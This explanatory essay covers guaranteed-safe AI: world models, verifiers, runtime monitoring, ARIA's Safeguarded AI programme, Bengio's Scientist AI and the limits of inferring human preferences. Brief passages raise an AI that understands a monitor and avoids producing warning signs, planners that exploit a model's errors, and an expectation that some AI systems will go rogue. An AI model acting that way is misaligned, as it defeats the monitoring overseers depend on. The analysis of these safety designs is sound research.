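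Proponents answer the objection about reality partly by arguing that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is an advantage. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any method. INDI, the drone controller with the smallest robustness gap, is a partial exception. Its designers still needed equations of flight, but fast feedback reduced how much they had to know about the wind in advance.

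Another reply is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, it must be operating in a world that can be modelled accurately. This is plausible, but an accurate model needn't be readable. For years LSTMs predicted river flow better than any equations hydrologists had written, and nobody could have audited them as a set of physical laws. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate.

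In these proposals, the world model specifies a set of things a person might do, without predicting which they will do, and the verifier must show that the plan is safe for all of them. Such a model can be vague and still be sound, meaning that reality never falls outside the set it allows. But it is hard to keep the set small enough to be useful. If the engineer allows for a wet table by letting the friction coefficient μ go down to 0.05, the fastest push the verifier can approve drops from 2.2 to 0.99 m/s. On an ordinary table with μ = 0.3, the box then moves at most 17 cm, compared with 82 cm before. Similarly, a car that had to be safe against everything a nearby pedestrian could physically do might never be allowed to move.

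Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system while it runs. If observations contradict the world model, a simpler backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. Verifying plans for only a short period also makes the proofs easier. Monitoring helps when signs of trouble appear early enough to act on. It would come too late for a box already sliding on a wet table, and an AI that understood the monitor might avoid producing those signs of trouble.

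The dispute is partly about which tasks the approach is for. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he expects that explicit software won't match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so the risks of machine learning systems would remain. Davidad considers a restricted domain of tasks that people could specify so tightly that only one answer is correct. He estimates that these tasks account for roughly 5 to 12% of GDP, but gives no derivation. On such tasks, a contained superintelligence could only give the correct answer or decline, so it couldn't hide anything harmful in its answer.

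### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that davidad used to direct. According to ARIA's programme page, it has £59 million in funding. The original plan was to build "gatekeeper" systems that would let frontier AI do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and clinical trials. This was meant to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

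Much of that plan has changed. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Nora Ammann, the new director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for the cancelled work went to software tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and made cybersecurity the first priority, although existing projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

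ARIA attributes these decisions to the speed of AI progress and to politics, so they aren't evidence that explicit world models failed. But the programme hasn't yet shown that such models work. In the 2026 interview, davidad said that the work on world modelling was still theoretical and that he expected useful tools at the end of 2027. He also said that the approach wasn't ready in time to serve as a strategy for avoiding dangerous superintelligence. He now expects some AI systems to go rogue, and hopes that well-behaved ones will use the tools to prove things to one another and cooperate against the rogue systems.

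The premises are easier to satisfy in cybersecurity. A programming language defines exactly what each instruction does, so a proof about a program starts from rules that people wrote and know completely. Ammann cites a project by the US defence agency DARPA in which verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood prolonged attacks by hired hackers on real systems, including a helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover.

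Ammann's thesis suggests that verification of scientific models of the climate, epidemics or the economy may have to aim for consistency, a lower target than correctness. A consistent model, such as HBV's equations, contains no contradictions but can still be wrong.

### Scientist AI and explicit hypotheses

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has developed a related idea with a different kind of model. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own to pursue. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses those theories to calculate the probability of an answer:

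P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) · P(theory | data)

The sum includes all the theories under consideration, each weighted by its probability given the data. Bengio and colleagues suggest that scientists could use the system for research, and that it could also act as a guardrail by estimating whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

In the sliding-box example, suppose the data from slow pushes leave two theories equally probable. One predicts that a push at 3 m/s will carry the box 153 cm and the other predicts 115 cm, on a table that ends after 140 cm. A network trained to minimise squared error might predict the average, 134 cm, and the push would look safe. A system that keeps the theories separate would report a 50% chance that the box will fall. It can't predict the distance any better than the network, so its OOD error may be no lower, but it can flag that the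 outcome is uncertain.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues study even more cautious guardrails, which rely on the most pessimistic of the theories that remain plausible instead of the average over all of them. As more data arrive, implausible theories drop out and the guardrails become less restrictive.

The designer of Scientist AI supplies a language for expressing explicit theories and a preference for simple ones, but the content of the theories comes from the data. By the definitions used here, this language and preference form a much weaker structural prior than an equation of motion. The data savings that researchers have measured for equations and symmetries are therefore weak evidence about Scientist AI, and poor results for a wrong equation are not direct evidence against it.

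The experiments are more relevant to how such a system would be built. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that calculating the exact probability of every theory is usually infeasible. They describe training a neural network to estimate those probabilities and sample likely theories, with an error that should shrink as training continues. But a network that infers theories from data does much the same job as the pendulum hybrid's encoder, which failed on slower pendulums. The network could make confident errors in unfamiliar conditions, where caution matters most. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest continuing to train the network while the system is in use, or estimating the network's error by sampling.

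The true theory must also be among the theories the system considers. If they all assume a dry table, more data will raise the probability the system assigns to the best dry-table theory, and the system will not warn that the table might be wet.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the design. Dalrymple and colleagues had placed an earlier version of his approach at level 2 of their scale, or level 4 if its models passed additional checks.

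### Models of human choice

A safety specification has to say what people want, and one way to find out is to infer it from what they do. In reward learning, a system observes people's choices and estimates a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how much they value it. This requires a model of how people turn preferences into choices. The usual one assumes that people choose better options more often but make random mistakes:

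P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two options. This equation is a structural prior about human behaviour, and when it is wrong, the system can learn the wrong goal.

Suppose someone presses the snooze button on 80% of mornings. By the equation, the reward for snoozing exceeds the reward for getting up by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.4, so an assistant that acted on this estimate would cancel the alarm. But if sleepiness temporarily adds 2 to the appeal of snoozing, the person's considered preference is 0.6 in favour of getting up, the opposite of what the assistant inferred. Ten thousand more mornings won't help, because they only make the estimate of 1.4 more precise. The wrong model also predicts the 80% rate exactly, so testing it on more mornings wouldn't reveal the error. If the person had to choose the night before, without the sleepiness, the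 wrong model would still predict snoozing 80% of the time, but the true figure would be 35%.

More varied data would not solve this problem, although pushes at 3 m/s would solve it for the sliding box. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show why in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They describe behaviour as the product of two unknowns, a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The person may like sleeping in and pursue it rationally, hate it and reliably do the opposite of what they want, or have no preferences and press the button by reflex. All three accounts fit every choice the person could make, morning or evening.

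Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as physicists usually do, doesn't help identify the sensible combination of planner and reward, because some absurd combinations are about as simple as any can be. Choosing the sensible one takes an assumption about which behaviour reflects what people really want, such as trusting the choice made the night before, and observations of behaviour can't supply that assumption.

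In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a system could learn people's biases instead of assuming them. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence moving around small grid worlds, and trained a neural network to imitate how each person planned. To get around the problem Armstrong and Mindermann had identified, they either gave the system some tasks with known rewards or started by assuming that people plan nearly optimally. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias, but this gain was much smaller than the accuracy lost by replacing an exact planner with a neural approximation. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learned and hand-specified models of people, the same compromise that hybrid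 models make in physics.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a small error in the hand-specified model of human behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also identify conditions under which the reward error is at most proportional to the model error, and support this with experiments on simulated and human data.

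The choice equation illustrates both results. If someone chooses A 51% of the time instead of 50%, the inferred difference in reward changes by 0.04. If they choose A 99.999% of the time instead of 99.99%, their behaviour changes by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but the inferred difference changes by 2.3. A system can therefore learn little about how strongly people care from choices they nearly always make the same way, including many of the choices that matter most for safety.

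Dalrymple and colleagues list the same difficulties among the obstacles to learning safety specifications, and add that a learned reward function is usually impossible to interpret. They also discuss cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI is uncertain about a person's reward function and must learn it from them while helping. A verifier could in principle prove that such an AI benefits the person. The proof would still depend on a model of how the person's behaviour relates to their preferences, so the assistant in the snooze example would pass verification.

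### Average accuracy and guarantees

Even where hybrids clearly won, most studies measured average error or typical success. The best version of TossingBot put 84% of objects into boxes at new positions, which is a large improvement for a throwing robot but useless as a guarantee. A prior can also lower the average error while raising the worst error. The river hybrid built on SHM nearly matched the LSTM on the median catchment but failed badly in far more catchments than the LSTM did.

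An AI that plans with a model makes this worse, because it tends to choose plans whose risks the model underestimates. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally risky plans using a world model whose risk estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The plan that looks safest will, on average, look safer than it is by 3.2 standard deviations of those errors. Dalrymple and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and conclude that specifications for strong planners must be highly accurate. The experiments did not test this effect, because they modeled rivers and pendulums, whose behavior does not exploit a model's errors.

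Physical systems also have laws that we can write down and that hold when conditions change. Nobody has an equivalent of momentum conservation for a company, a government or an election, and people change their behaviour when they learn that a model is predicting it. Computer networks are an intermediate case. Each program follows exact rules, but the network also includes employees who click on links, administrators who change settings and attackers who look for whatever the model left out.

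The three-way comparisons on pendulums, pushed objects, drones and rivers each cover one narrow task, and none involves a general-purpose agent. El Asri and colleagues came closest with their experiments on simulated control, but they trained a separate controller for each task and included none based on the equations alone. A relevant comparison would give the same agent a hand-written, a learned and a hybrid model of, say, an office network, then move it to networks with different software and users. It would need to measure rare serious violations as well as average scores, and let the agent search for plans that exploit each model's errors.
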